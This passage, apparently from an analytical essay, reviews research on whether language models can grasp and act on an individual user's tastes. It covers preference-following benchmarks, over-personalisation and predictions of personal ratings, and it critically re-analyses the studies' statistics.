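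Nguyen also reports an objection from the literary scholar Leif Weatherby, who rejects the idea that taste is the last thing unique to humans. Weatherby argues that language models already incorporate "judgments of taste" from works of criticism and from people's ratings of responses. He is right about what goes into the models. But a mixture of millions of people's judgements is not one person's history, so it would be surprising if it gave a model the kind of taste Nguyen describes. It could still give a model leanings, meaning a regular tendency to choose some things over others.

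*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found many such leanings in short answers. The researchers asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, first names or fictional cities. Each pair appeared in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. The models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. They favoured names popular for babies born in 2020 over older names, and most favoured names that begin with a vowel.

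The wording of the question affected these leanings. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which name it "would put first", it nearly always chose the one that came first in the alphabet. When they asked which number it would "personally fancy", about a third of its choices contradicted the best single ranking they could construct from its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first name listed 82% of the time. People also give inconsistent answers about things they don't care about, but someone whose favourite name depended this much on the order of the options would hardly count as having a taste in names.

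In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for shared preferences in Korean pop music. They asked models to play an experienced critic and devoted fan and to compare songs or silent music videos by the same girl group. The study covered 14 groups. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical.

W ranged across the groups from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos and from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs. The difference is larger than it looks, because chance produces more apparent agreement when there are fewer rankings. Random rankings would average about 0.04 for the 28 model versions that judged videos and about 0.17 for the six that judged songs.

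But the 28 versions came from only five model families, and some were the same model with a reasoning mode switched on or off, so their rankings were not fully independent. The researchers collected no human ratings, so the agreement doesn't show that the models recognised good videos. They did compare the rankings with early YouTube views for three of the groups. All three correlations were positive, but only one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' shared leanings may partly reflect what audiences like and partly result from similar training data and methods.

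### The secretary who liked the phrase

Disputes about whether a model "has taste" often confuse three abilities. The first is having a taste of one's own, which means liking some things more than others, perhaps with feeling and for reasons that come from life experience. The second is recognising what people generally admire. The third, which an assistant needs most, is knowing what a particular user likes.

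A secretary who has typed her employer's letters for twenty years may like the phrase "in this time of profound sorrow", but she leaves it out of his drafts because she knows he always crosses it out. Her own taste doesn't affect the choice. She also doesn't need to know whether critics would admire his letters. If he had an eccentric love of semicolons, she could learn it from his corrections without knowing it was eccentric.

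She does have to notice what he notices. If he wants warmth and hates gush, she must be able to tell which sentences he would find warm and which he would find gushing. This ability is close to what Sibley meant by taste, and a system without senses might lack it. But in principle she could learn to make these distinctions from his corrections without enjoying warm sentences herself. We would need to test whether a model can learn to make them for a particular user.

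A model that has learned only what people call beautiful could also misjudge what they want for themselves. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate texts by four models and then choose a model. Those choosing for "beauty" favoured concise writing, while those choosing for personal use favoured originality and good prose.

What people generally admire is nevertheless a useful first guess at what one person will like. In the study of photographs, the models' ratings were closer to a given participant's ratings than another participant's were, even though the other participant had a body and a taste. The average of all the human ratings was closer still. None of these ratings were attempts to predict anyone's taste, but they show that having a taste does not guarantee matching someone else's.

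A model's leanings become a problem when they leak into its judgement of what the user would like. People have the same weakness when they predict one another's tastes. Suppose that a model's estimate of how much she will like a draft is a mixture:

estimate = (1 − w) × her liking + w × the model's own leaning,

where w is the weight of the leaning. Say she would give draft A a 7 and draft B a 6, while the model's leanings give A a 4 and B an 8. At w = 0.2, both drafts get an estimate of 6.4. With any greater weight, the model offers her the wrong one. If she felt more strongly and would give the drafts 9 and 5, the model would still choose correctly until w reached 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a modest leaning can decide close calls.

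## Does a good description of a user's taste show that the model can act on it?

Even a model that set aside its own leanings could write the user the wrong letter, because describing a taste and acting on it are different tasks. In people the two abilities usually go together. Someone who can explain what plain, warm prose is, for example, can normally recognise it and write a passable sentence of it. Models may be different, since in the experiment with abstract nouns they did far better at rating the nouns than at listing associations.

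### What a definition proves about a person

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a teacher can learn so much about a student from a short exam. A haiku, for example, has lines of five, seven and five syllables. There are endless possible ways to misunderstand this, but people misunderstand it in only a few. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will define the haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in the haikus she writes, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

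Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each text as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any interpretation a person might hold that matches f* on S also matches it everywhere else. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has therefore understood the concept.

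Correct answers to the keystone questions don't show that a language model understands a concept, because it may interpret the concept in a way that no person would. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation still differs from the correct one, f*. The term comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with no houses behind them. The argument resembles Maudlin's point about imitation fruit.

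### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Each model defined each concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it further questions that required using the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that the model got wrong.

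| Task | Example | Wrong after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 28% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Generate | Invent a game in which given players have a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to write in that scheme, its words didn't rhyme, and when asked about the result, it seemed to recognise this. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

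A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, replies that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also points out that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. This is a serious gap, because they checked only informally that someone who understood the concepts would do better. Some of the "errors" may be disagreements, since the examples of psychological bias came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts can differ about such cases.

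The researchers doubled the error rate for classification, published as 0.55, so that guessing would score 1. They did not double the other two rates. The post also objects to the doubling, but it halves the other two rates as well, which makes the models look better than they were.

The claim about humans may be too strong, but the results still show that a correct definition was weak evidence that the model would pass the generation task. The models gave about 211 correct definitions and 13 wrong ones. After the correct ones, they passed about 127 generation tasks and failed about 84. Suppose they also failed after every wrong definition, which is the assumption most favourable to definitions as evidence. Correct definitions would then have preceded all of the successes and 84 of the 97 failures, or 87%. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.15, barely higher than the 1.12 in the invented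 figures for the perceptive paragraph.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat with models from late 2026. Newer models presumably rhyme better. A second experiment shows mixed progress. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while the newer o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. However, DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 but no better at generating examples, and worse at editing them.

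### "I don't like jazz"

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the user's problem with PrefEval, a test containing 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. For example, a user says she doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers designed the questions so that a good answer for most people would probably go against the user's stated preference.

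The researchers separated the preference from the question with up to 300 unrelated exchanges from real chatbot conversations. They also varied how the preference came up. The user might state it in one sentence, reveal it by choosing among options, or mention it in passing during a longer chat. The researchers then used Claude 3 Sonnet to judge whether the answer respected the preference and was still helpful. They checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and found an error rate of 5%.

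When ten exchanges separated a plainly stated preference from the question it applied to, the six main models followed the preference only 10% to 17% of the time on average. On questions about restaurants, two more advanced models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each did so 7% of the time, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so 50% of the time.

The researchers then added a reminder after the question, asking the model to take the earlier discussion into account and "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference". They also tried retrieval, in which a search program finds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. The table shows how often Claude 3 Sonnet followed a plainly stated preference.

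| Exchanges in between | No help | Reminder | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 99% | 92% |
| 70 | 8% | 87% | 78% |
| 300 | 8% | 55% | 70% |

The reminder did not work this well for every model. Llama 3 70B rose from 12% to only 46% at ten exchanges.

### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in the 1960s, helps explain what went wrong in PrefEval. Competence is what a speaker knows about her language, and performance is what she does with it on a particular occasion. For example, a tired speaker may garble a sentence even though she still knows the grammar.

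The reminder was the same sentence every time and never mentioned jazz, so Claude 3 Sonnet had to find the preference by itself and work out that it counted against a jazz club. Since it nearly always managed this over ten exchanges, its earlier failures were mostly failures of performance, in which the model had some functional understanding of preferences but did not use it.

A multiple-choice version of the test supports the same conclusion. Only one of the four answers respected the preference, and the six models picked it 42% to 74% of the time at about the same distance without a reminder. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Towards Natural Personalization* that models can sometimes pick the right option because it is the odd one out, without knowing what the user likes.

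The reminder also removes the need to notice that the user has a relevant preference, which an assistant normally has to pick out from dozens of other remarks. A friend who knows you are vegetarian but books a steakhouse six times out of seven unless someone reminds her understands what a vegetarian is, but you would hardly say that she understands what you want from a dinner. At 300 exchanges, even a reminder is often not enough, and the better results with retrieval suggest that the model has trouble finding the remark that states the preference.

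The distinction also matters for the potemkin results. If GPT-4o could tell that its own lines didn't rhyme, it had information about rhyme that it failed to use while writing. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the model's grasp of the concept is incoherent. Both accounts could be true if one mechanism in the model recognises rhymes and another chooses words. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude more moderately, from this and similar evidence, that models have "understanding-in-use that is real but uneven". That also seems the best reading of the PrefEval results.

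### Do newer models still need reminding?

Guo and colleagues built a harder successor to PrefEval, with 1,300 preferences belonging to 100 invented users. Some users state a preference directly, and others only hint at it over several conversations. GPT-5 and its smaller version clearly outperformed the other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But they scored lower as the preferences became less explicit and the history grew to about 142,000 tokens, and a reminder still helped them.

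The researchers also tested preferences that a user had not stated but that followed from one she had stated. Someone who wants eco-friendly cosmetics, for example, may want eco-friendly cleaning products for the same reason. GPT-5 did worse on these unstated preferences, even with a reminder, than on the stated ones without a reminder.

A model can also follow a preference about content and miss one about form. In *LikeBench* (2025), where simulated users talked with five models, GPT-5 was the best at adapting what it knew to the user. It was not the best at matching length, because it often gave long, thorough answers to users who preferred short ones.

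*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests how models reason about preferences, and it includes GPT-6 Astra, which is much newer than GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra got 66% of the preference tasks right in their original wording and 99% when the requirements were in an explicit, structured format. Claude 5 Sonnet got 94% and 97%. So GPT-6 Astra could reason from clearly stated requirements, but it often failed to work them out from the original wording. This is more worrying than forgetting an old remark, because working out what someone's words require is part of understanding them.

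### When a preference does not belong

Every question in PrefEval has a relevant preference, so a model could score well by applying every preference it knew to everything it wrote. An assistant that did this would irritate users. Researchers call this over-personalisation, and it matters more now that assistants store users' preferences and reuse them in later conversations.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave ten models the stored preferences of invented users and asked them to write formal messages, for example to a tax official or a bank. A preference for bold headings might suit such a message, but a preference for jokes would not. The researchers kept only cases on which three annotators agreed. Every model could list the stored preferences perfectly, but one loan application still greeted the bank with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the preferences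 that suited the message and 41% of those that didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 89% and 86%.

A general instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences helped, as it did in PrefEval. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 86% to 13% and GPT-5.2's from 41% to 22%, and both models still applied about as many of the suitable preferences.

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (September 2026), Jang, Jun and Lee tried to find out where such errors arise. They divided the task into three stages: knowing whether a preference applies, deciding whether to apply or suppress it, and writing an answer that follows the decision. They tested four models with publicly available weights on Yoon and colleagues' messages and on two versions of a benchmark from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026). In one version the preferences were stated,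 and in the other the model had to infer them from earlier chats.

In the first stage, the researchers trained linear probes on the models' activations. In the middle and later layers, the probes usually predicted correctly which preferences applied, even when the model was asked to write rather than judge. With shuffled labels as a control, they did no better than chance. The activations therefore contained information about the preferences, whether or not the models used it.

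The second-stage score is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model labelled as unsuitable. GPT-5.4 scored the finished answers from 1 to 10 for leakage, meaning how strongly the unsuitable preferences showed. The table gives results for the formal messages.

| Model | Correctly rejected, decision only | Correctly rejected, answer to follow | Leakage, answer only | Leakage, decision then answer | Leakage, decision in a separate request |
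|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 19% | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 66% | 9.0 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 77% | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 90% | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

When a model wrote down its decisions before answering, the researchers could see whether the decision or the answer had failed. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model followed a wrong decision more often than it ignored a right one. Its decisions were also usually worse than when it had to decide without answering.

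To explain this, Jang and colleagues computed a score for each decision,

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress),

where p is the probability the model gives to each label. Telling the smallest model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised its scores on the formal messages by about 3 on average. Telling it to write a fixed phrase afterwards raised them by only 0.1. A rise of 3 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, so a preference that had a 10% chance of being applied would now have a 69% chance. Suitable preferences still tended to score higher than unsuitable ones. The model could tell them apart about as well as before, but it had become readier to apply both.

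Subtracting the average shift from the scores raised the smallest model's correct rejections from 15% to 71% on the messages used for this test. This is good evidence that the bias causes some of the errors.

I doubt that it explains most of the leakage in ordinary writing. When Gemma stated its decisions and then wrote an answer, it applied fewer of the suitable preferences, but it still rejected 90% of the unsuitable ones, and its leakage score was only 1.8. When it wrote without stating any decisions, the score was 9.4. The fall in correct rejections from 99% to 90% is too small to explain that difference. The model probably doesn't weigh each preference unless the prompt makes it do so. This would again be a failure to use available information, as in PrefEval.

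Other evidence is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. Giving another model, GPT-OSS-20B, more room to reason barely changed its leakage. *OP-Bench* (2026) attributes over-personalisation partly to models paying too much attention to retrieved memories, even irrelevant ones. Deciding in a separate request didn't eliminate leakage either, which stayed between about 4.5 and 6.2 out of 10 on Feng and colleagues' benchmark. All four models are far smaller than the leading assistants, which may fail in other ways.

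### Two bad letters

The user could receive a bad condolence letter for either of these reasons. The model may correctly tell her that warmth comes from a remembered detail, then open the letter with "in this time of profound sorrow". She can get some evidence of which reason applies by replying only that it should keep to what she said about her prose. If the next draft mentions how the husband used to bring in her bins, the model had the information it needed but hadn't used it. If the next draft swaps the phrase for "your beloved angel is at peace", the model probably hasn't grasped what she means by "warm".

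In the second case, the letter is plain and warm but contains a pun, because she once told the assistant that she loves puns. The model remembered her taste accurately but misjudged when it applies. Asking for fewer puns in general would be the wrong correction, since she still wants them in birthday cards. Even "plain, warm prose" might not suit the letter if she originally used that phrase about the novels she reads.

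It is hard to know how often a leading model would make the second mistake in a letter like hers. Yoon and colleagues left out messages whose tone depends on a personal relationship, such as one to a former partner, because people would disagree about them. A condolence letter to a neighbour is such a message. If the user had traded puns over the fence with the widow and her husband for years, one pun might be the best line in the letter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suits such cases better because it asks users themselves to judge replies that use their stored information in different ways.

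She could also ask the assistant which of her stored preferences suit this letter, correct its list, and then request the letter separately. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that this would prevent some mistakes. But she would learn less about how well the assistant understands her when she doesn't help it.

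## How well do models predict what a particular person will like?

An assistant can follow all of a user's stated preferences and still fail to predict which of two letters she would send when both are plain, warm and free of puns, as she asked. Researchers test this ability by having the model predict held-out choices or ratings, which a person has made but which were not given to the model. They count how often it predicts the choices correctly or measure how far its predicted ratings are from the real ones.

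### What a prediction has to beat

Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% of a user's choices between pairs of draft letters. Guessing would get 50%, but almost everyone prefers a letter that remembers the dead man's kindness to one that misspells his name, so a model could beat chance without knowing anything about this user. The pooled baseline, a prediction made from everyone's preferences together, shows how far such general knowledge goes. The difference is the personal gain:

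personal gain = accuracy with the user's data − accuracy of the pooled baseline.

If a model predicts 70% of a person's choices correctly and the pooled baseline predicts 66%, only the 4-point gain is evidence that the model has learned something about that person. Both figures must be measured on the same choices. Ideally they also come from the same kind of model, since otherwise the gain may only show that one model is better than the other.

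Pooling people's preferences works worst when they want different things. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled the individual preferences of 101 readers from 17 measurable features of stories. One group, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop and how the emotional tone shifts. A model of the average reader could fit both groups badly. The division may be partly an artefact, though, because the lay readers and the experts judged different collections of stories on different scales.

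Other people's guesses are a useful comparison because they show how well humans understand one another's tastes. If a model predicts a person's tastes as well as a human stranger could, its performance is respectable, even if it is often wrong.

A person's ratings can change when she rates the same things again, and this retest variability limits how accurately any predictor can predict them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

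If these people repeated their own choices 68% of the time, the best possible predictor would score somewhere between 68% and 80%, ignoring ties and the uncertainty from so small a sample. The figure depends on how their inconsistency is spread across pairs. If a person picks her usual favourite 80% of the time in every pair, her two choices will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and a predictor that always named her usual favourite would be right 80% of the time. If she is instead certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random in the rest, her choices will also match 68% of the time, but no predictor could average more than 68%.

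Suppose each of a person's ratings is her settled liking plus a random amount. Two ratings of the same letter differ by the gap between two random amounts, while a perfect prediction of her settled liking is off by only one. If these amounts follow a bell curve, the average difference between her two ratings is √2, or about 1.4, times the average error of the perfect prediction. A model can therefore predict her rating more accurately than her own earlier rating does, without knowing her taste better than she does.

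### Thirty people and 300 photographs

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, who had earlier compared people's and models' sense of beauty, made all these comparisons in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026). They recruited 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men. Each participant rated 300 photographs of people, animals, scenery, buildings and plants from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The researchers held out 45 of the photographs for the test.

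Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed each participant by text. One copy of the model asked the questions while another analysed the answers and suggested what to explore next. The 35 questions covered the subjects and stories the participant liked in pictures, the emotions and physical reactions that pictures caused, and the participant's likes and dislikes outside photography.

The prediction system started with an image-only model, a neural network that had learned to predict average ratings from a large public collection and was then adjusted to the participant's other 255 ratings. Claude received the photographs that a provisional model had got most wrong, along with notes from the interview, and proposed new features to look for, described in words. A second language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph, and a final statistical model combined these scores with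 the image-only model's prediction.

The full system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the image-only model. The difference of 0.012 is about a fortieth of one step on the rating scale, but it was statistically significant, and the full system did better for 70% of the participants. The difference measures what the language models added, including the interview. It doesn't measure the gain from personalisation, because the image-only model had also learned from each person's ratings.

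The improvement was larger for photographs that participants gave the top rating, where the full system cut the error by 21% on average. Abe and colleagues suggest that tastes differ most over pictures people love. However, there were only 59 such ratings. A system that predicted higher scores for everything would also do better on these photographs, and worse on others.

### What the interview added

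In an appendix, Abe and colleagues report that the system's average error was 0.552 without the interview and 0.549 with it. Without the interview, the system's advantage over the image-only model was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the interview "plays a crucial role".

The evidence for this is very weak. The interview reduced the error by only 0.003, and a result that loses significance after such a small change was barely significant to begin with. The appendix also reports nine other versions of the system, which combined the features in different ways. Eight of them had a lower error without the interview, and the ninth had the same error to three decimal places. Five of the ten versions used only the language models' features, without the image-only model's predictions, and all five did worse than the image-only model. Participants may have told Claude a lot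 about their taste, but the system got little or no measurable benefit from it.

To compare the system with people, the researchers asked each participant to predict the ratings of five others. The guessers saw each person's 255 ratings and interview notes, and had no time limit. On average, they did worse than every other predictor. The table shows how often each predictor beat the best of a participant's five guessers.

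| Predictor | Information used | Participants for whom it beat the best human guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 255 ratings and the interview | 22 of 30 |
| Image-only model | 255 ratings | 22 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 12 ratings of similar photographs | 17 of 30 |
| The participant's own retest | Rating the photographs again | 14 of 30 |
| Pooled baseline | Average rating by the other 29 participants | 8 of 30 |

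This comparison is demanding because it uses the best of five human guessers, chosen after the fact. The image-only model passes it as often as the full system does, so the language models do not explain why the system beats people.

GPT-4o's result is better evidence about language models, because GPT-4o beat the pooled baseline using only a few of each participant's ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did equally well. But part of the advantage may have come from learning how generously each person rated. If someone rarely gives more than a 3, a model can reduce its error by lowering all its predictions for her, without learning which photographs she likes. Knowing that she gives low ratings would not help the model choose between two drafts of a letter for her.

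Abe and colleagues also argue that people guess badly because they project their own taste onto others. For each photograph, they subtracted the target's rating from the guess and from the guesser's own rating. The two differences were positively correlated for nearly every guesser. But subtracting the same number from both tends to produce a positive correlation by itself. If the target gives a photograph a 1, for example, almost any guess will be higher, and so will almost any other person's rating. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people project their tastes, though they may well do so.

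When participants rated the 45 photographs again at least two weeks later, their new ratings differed from their first ones by more than the system's average error. The researchers suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person could later. A simpler explanation is that people's ratings vary somewhat at random, and the system's error includes this variation from only one set of ratings, while the difference between two sets includes it from both. Between the two sessions, the participants had also answered 35 questions about their taste and studied five other people's ratings, which may have changed how they saw the photographs.

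The study supports a modest claim of functional understanding. The system had information about a person's taste that it could use to predict their response to photographs it had not seen. Most of that information was in the image-only model, which could not describe anyone's taste in words. The perceptive paragraph about the condolence letter may be the opposite case, a good description from a model that cannot predict what the person will like.

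### Sixty readers

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with prose and poetry. They paid 60 people to choose between 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words each, taken from old and modern novels, online fiction, poems and some AI-written texts. Three readers judged each pair. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement this low clearly left room for a personal model to improve on a pooled one.

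The best personal model was a small neural network that scores texts but does not write them. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on 90 of a reader's choices and tested it on the other 10, repeating the process until every choice had served as a test. It predicted 75.8% of the choices correctly. A version trained on the majority vote for each pair predicted 67.7% of those votes.

The gap of about 8 points between the two figures doesn't measure the gain from personalisation, because the personal model predicted individual choices and the collective model predicted majority votes. The personal figure is also too high, because the researchers trained each copy in ten rounds, tested it after every round and kept its best result. With only ten test choices, a model that guessed at random and independently in each round would average about 74% in its best round. Real rounds resemble one another,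 so the actual inflation must be smaller, but the published results don't show by how much.

It is possible to estimate roughly what the collective model would have scored on individual choices. A kappa of 0.14 means that two readers picked the same text about 57% of the time, assuming that they never answered "unsure" and had no habit of choosing the first or second text. In groups of three, that implies unanimous votes on about 36% of pairs and two-to-one votes on the rest, so a reader would side with the majority about 79% of the time. A model that is right about 67.7% of majority votes would then be right about a particular reader's choice roughly

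0.677 × 0.79 + 0.323 × 0.21 ≈ 60%

of the time. The true figure may be a little higher, because unanimous votes are probably easier to predict.

A simpler statistical method, which did not involve choosing the best round, correctly predicted about 62% of a reader's choices. The language model o4-mini predicted about 61% when given a profile that another model had written from the reader's choices. Adding the reader's own description of her tastes made no difference. By this estimate, personalisation improved both methods' predictions by only one or two percentage points. It probably helped the fine-tuned network more, but a cleaner test is needed to measure how much more.

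Language models did worst when they received five of a reader's choices as examples. They correctly predicted only 55% to 56% of that reader's other choices, and would probably have done better by ignoring the examples. With no examples, o4-mini predicted the majority vote about as well as the trained collective model. It seems to have had a fair idea of what readers in general like, but to have inferred too much from a few of one reader's choices.

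### Good taste in general

Predicting what people in general like is not easy for models either. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, ranging from stories and poems to advertisements and eulogies. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs that differed greatly in length, so that a model could not succeed by spotting mistakes or favouring the longer text.

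This matters for assistants because preference tuning often relies on reward models, which approximate people's judgements of answers. Ying and colleagues note that such models reach 95% accuracy on an older benchmark, where the worse answer is often unsafe, incorrect or off-task. On the new benchmark, where guessing gives 50%, four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7%, and fourteen language models used as judges without special training averaged 53.9%.

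A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing did much better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The researchers conclude that judging style requires explicit reasoning. But two similar reward models scored only between 50% and 63%, and language models that reason at length did no better than those that don't. Something else about the winning model may therefore explain its success. The average for ordinary reward models is also uncertain, because two of them have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

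Even a perfect score on WritingPreferenceBench would not show that a model understands any particular person. The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, and by a clear margin. This suits a measure of shared taste, but it removes many cases where readers differ. A model could therefore get every pair right and still have a personal gain of zero. The benchmark does show that a good pooled baseline is hard to achieve, since many models from 2025 lacked one for creative writing.

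### The user who does not fit the type

A model can seem to know a user when it is guessing from her age, job or nationality. Suppose it has gathered that the user with the condolence letter is an elderly woman living in a village. It might add a Bible verse, which would please many users who fit that description. If she is an atheist who has mentioned that she dislikes sermons, the verse shows that the model relied on her demographic group and overlooked what she had said about herself.

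*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can distinguish replies that suit a particular user from replies that are only reasonable. The researchers invented 1,000 users and wrote long chat histories in which the users' preferences mostly emerge in passing. For example, someone who asks for help with an email may reveal what she likes to eat. The model then answers a new request. In one version of the test, it chooses among four reasonable replies, only one of which suits the user, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

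The researchers had GPT-5 write a preference for a given user, then guess from the preference alone who would be likely to hold it. They labelled the preference stereotypical if the guess resembled the user and anti-stereotypical if it described an opposite sort of person. Across six OpenAI models from 2025, accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones.

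A stereotype is a pooled baseline for a group, so the 16-point fall suggests that much of the models' success, though not all of it, came from knowledge of groups. If a model inferred some preferences correctly from the conversations and guessed the rest at random, a score of 33.0% would mean that it inferred about one in nine, and 48.9% about one in three. But stereotypes make a guess more likely to be right when the preference fits the stereotype and less likely when it doesn't, so the true share was probably between these two estimates.

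The models did even worse when the conversation included someone else's preferences, which they had to distinguish from the user's. Accuracy was 17.5%, which is below chance, though it varied widely. A model that read a friend's message asking for something lavish and devout might write the widow a letter that suits the friend instead of her.

Memory limits do not seem to explain these failures, because cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 hardly changed the scores. Jiang and colleagues then trained a far smaller model on similar questions about other invented users. It scored 54% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 46% for GPT-5. Another version kept about 2,000 tokens of notes on the user, updated them as it read, and scored 55% using only those notes. So models can learn to infer more about users from their passing remarks. Some of the improvement may be specific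 to the test, though, since GPT-5 generated both the training data and the test questions, and no real users took part.

### What forty choices can teach

People who use an assistant for months make many small choices between answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas estimated in November 2026 how much an assistant could learn from these choices. They used 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the one they prefer.

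Their choice model gives each answer a value V for each user. It depends on how accurate the answer is, which AI model wrote it and 13 features of style, such as length, tables, emoji, links and hedging. Leaving aside votes that both answers are bad, the probability that the user prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

If two answers have equal value to a user, she would choose each 50% of the time. For a typical question, a table adds 0.16 to an answer's value for the average user. She would therefore choose it over an otherwise identical answer without a table 54% of the time. But tastes for tables vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.78. For a user one standard deviation below the average, a table changes the value by 0.16 − 0.78 = −0.62, so she would choose the answer with the table only 35% of the time. The model estimates that 42% of users prefer answers without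 tables and 46% dislike emoji.

The researchers then simulated users with tastes drawn from these distributions. For each question, a program chose which of ten AI models' answers to show the user. When it knew only the average user's tastes, its choice beat the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average, 53% of the time. When it knew the simulated user's exact tastes, its choice won 65% of the time. After learning from 40 of the user's choices, it won 60% of the time, 7 points more than when it knew only average tastes. Measured by the value of the answers, learning from 10 choices closed 29% of the gap between knowing average tastes and knowing the user's exact tastes, and learning from 40 closed 58%.

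The program could do this with a rather poor estimate of the user's tastes. In a related simulation, where the user chose between randomly paired answers, estimated tastes correlated with true tastes at only 0.39 after 40 choices. Functional understanding may not require an accurate account of everything a person likes. If she has two or three strong preferences, a model that gets those right will predict many of her choices.

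Fradkin and colleagues also tested whether a language model could act on knowledge of a user's tastes. They turned the strongest tastes of each of 100 simulated users into at most four instructions, such as to keep the answer short or leave out emoji, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 questions for each user. The answers written with these instructions beat Gemini's ordinary answers 68% of the time when judged by the intended user's tastes, but only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's. If the instructions had made the answers better in general, those answers would have won on both measures. Instructions based on tastes learned from 40 choices produced 63% of the improvement that instructions based on the user's exact tastes did.

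All of these wins are predictions. No person compared the steered answers with the ordinary ones, whereas in *PRISM-X*, a 2026 experiment on personalised models, real users judged models adapted to them. The Arena study used the same choice model to supply the users' tastes, shape the instructions and score the results. The 68% figure therefore shows that Gemini could follow instructions about style without losing much accuracy, and that this would please users who resembled the simulated ones. Links accounted for 42% of the improvement, and the choice model counts links whether or not they work.

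The choice model also assumes that a person's tastes last, which can't be confirmed from the votes. Arena seldom records that two votes came from the same person, and when it does, the votes are mostly from one sitting. Some of the variation in taste may come from people who wanted a table on Monday and a short paragraph on Tuesday. If so, 40 past choices would be less useful for predicting the next one than the simulation suggests.

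The choice of features matters even more for a condolence letter. The study's features can show whether this user likes long answers, bullet points or links, but none of them measures warmth. The closest is positive tone, and the estimated differences between users' tastes for it were close to zero. An assistant that learned only these tastes would leave emoji out of the letter but could not predict which sentences she would find gushing.

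## Can users' own reports, approval or automated scores settle the matter?

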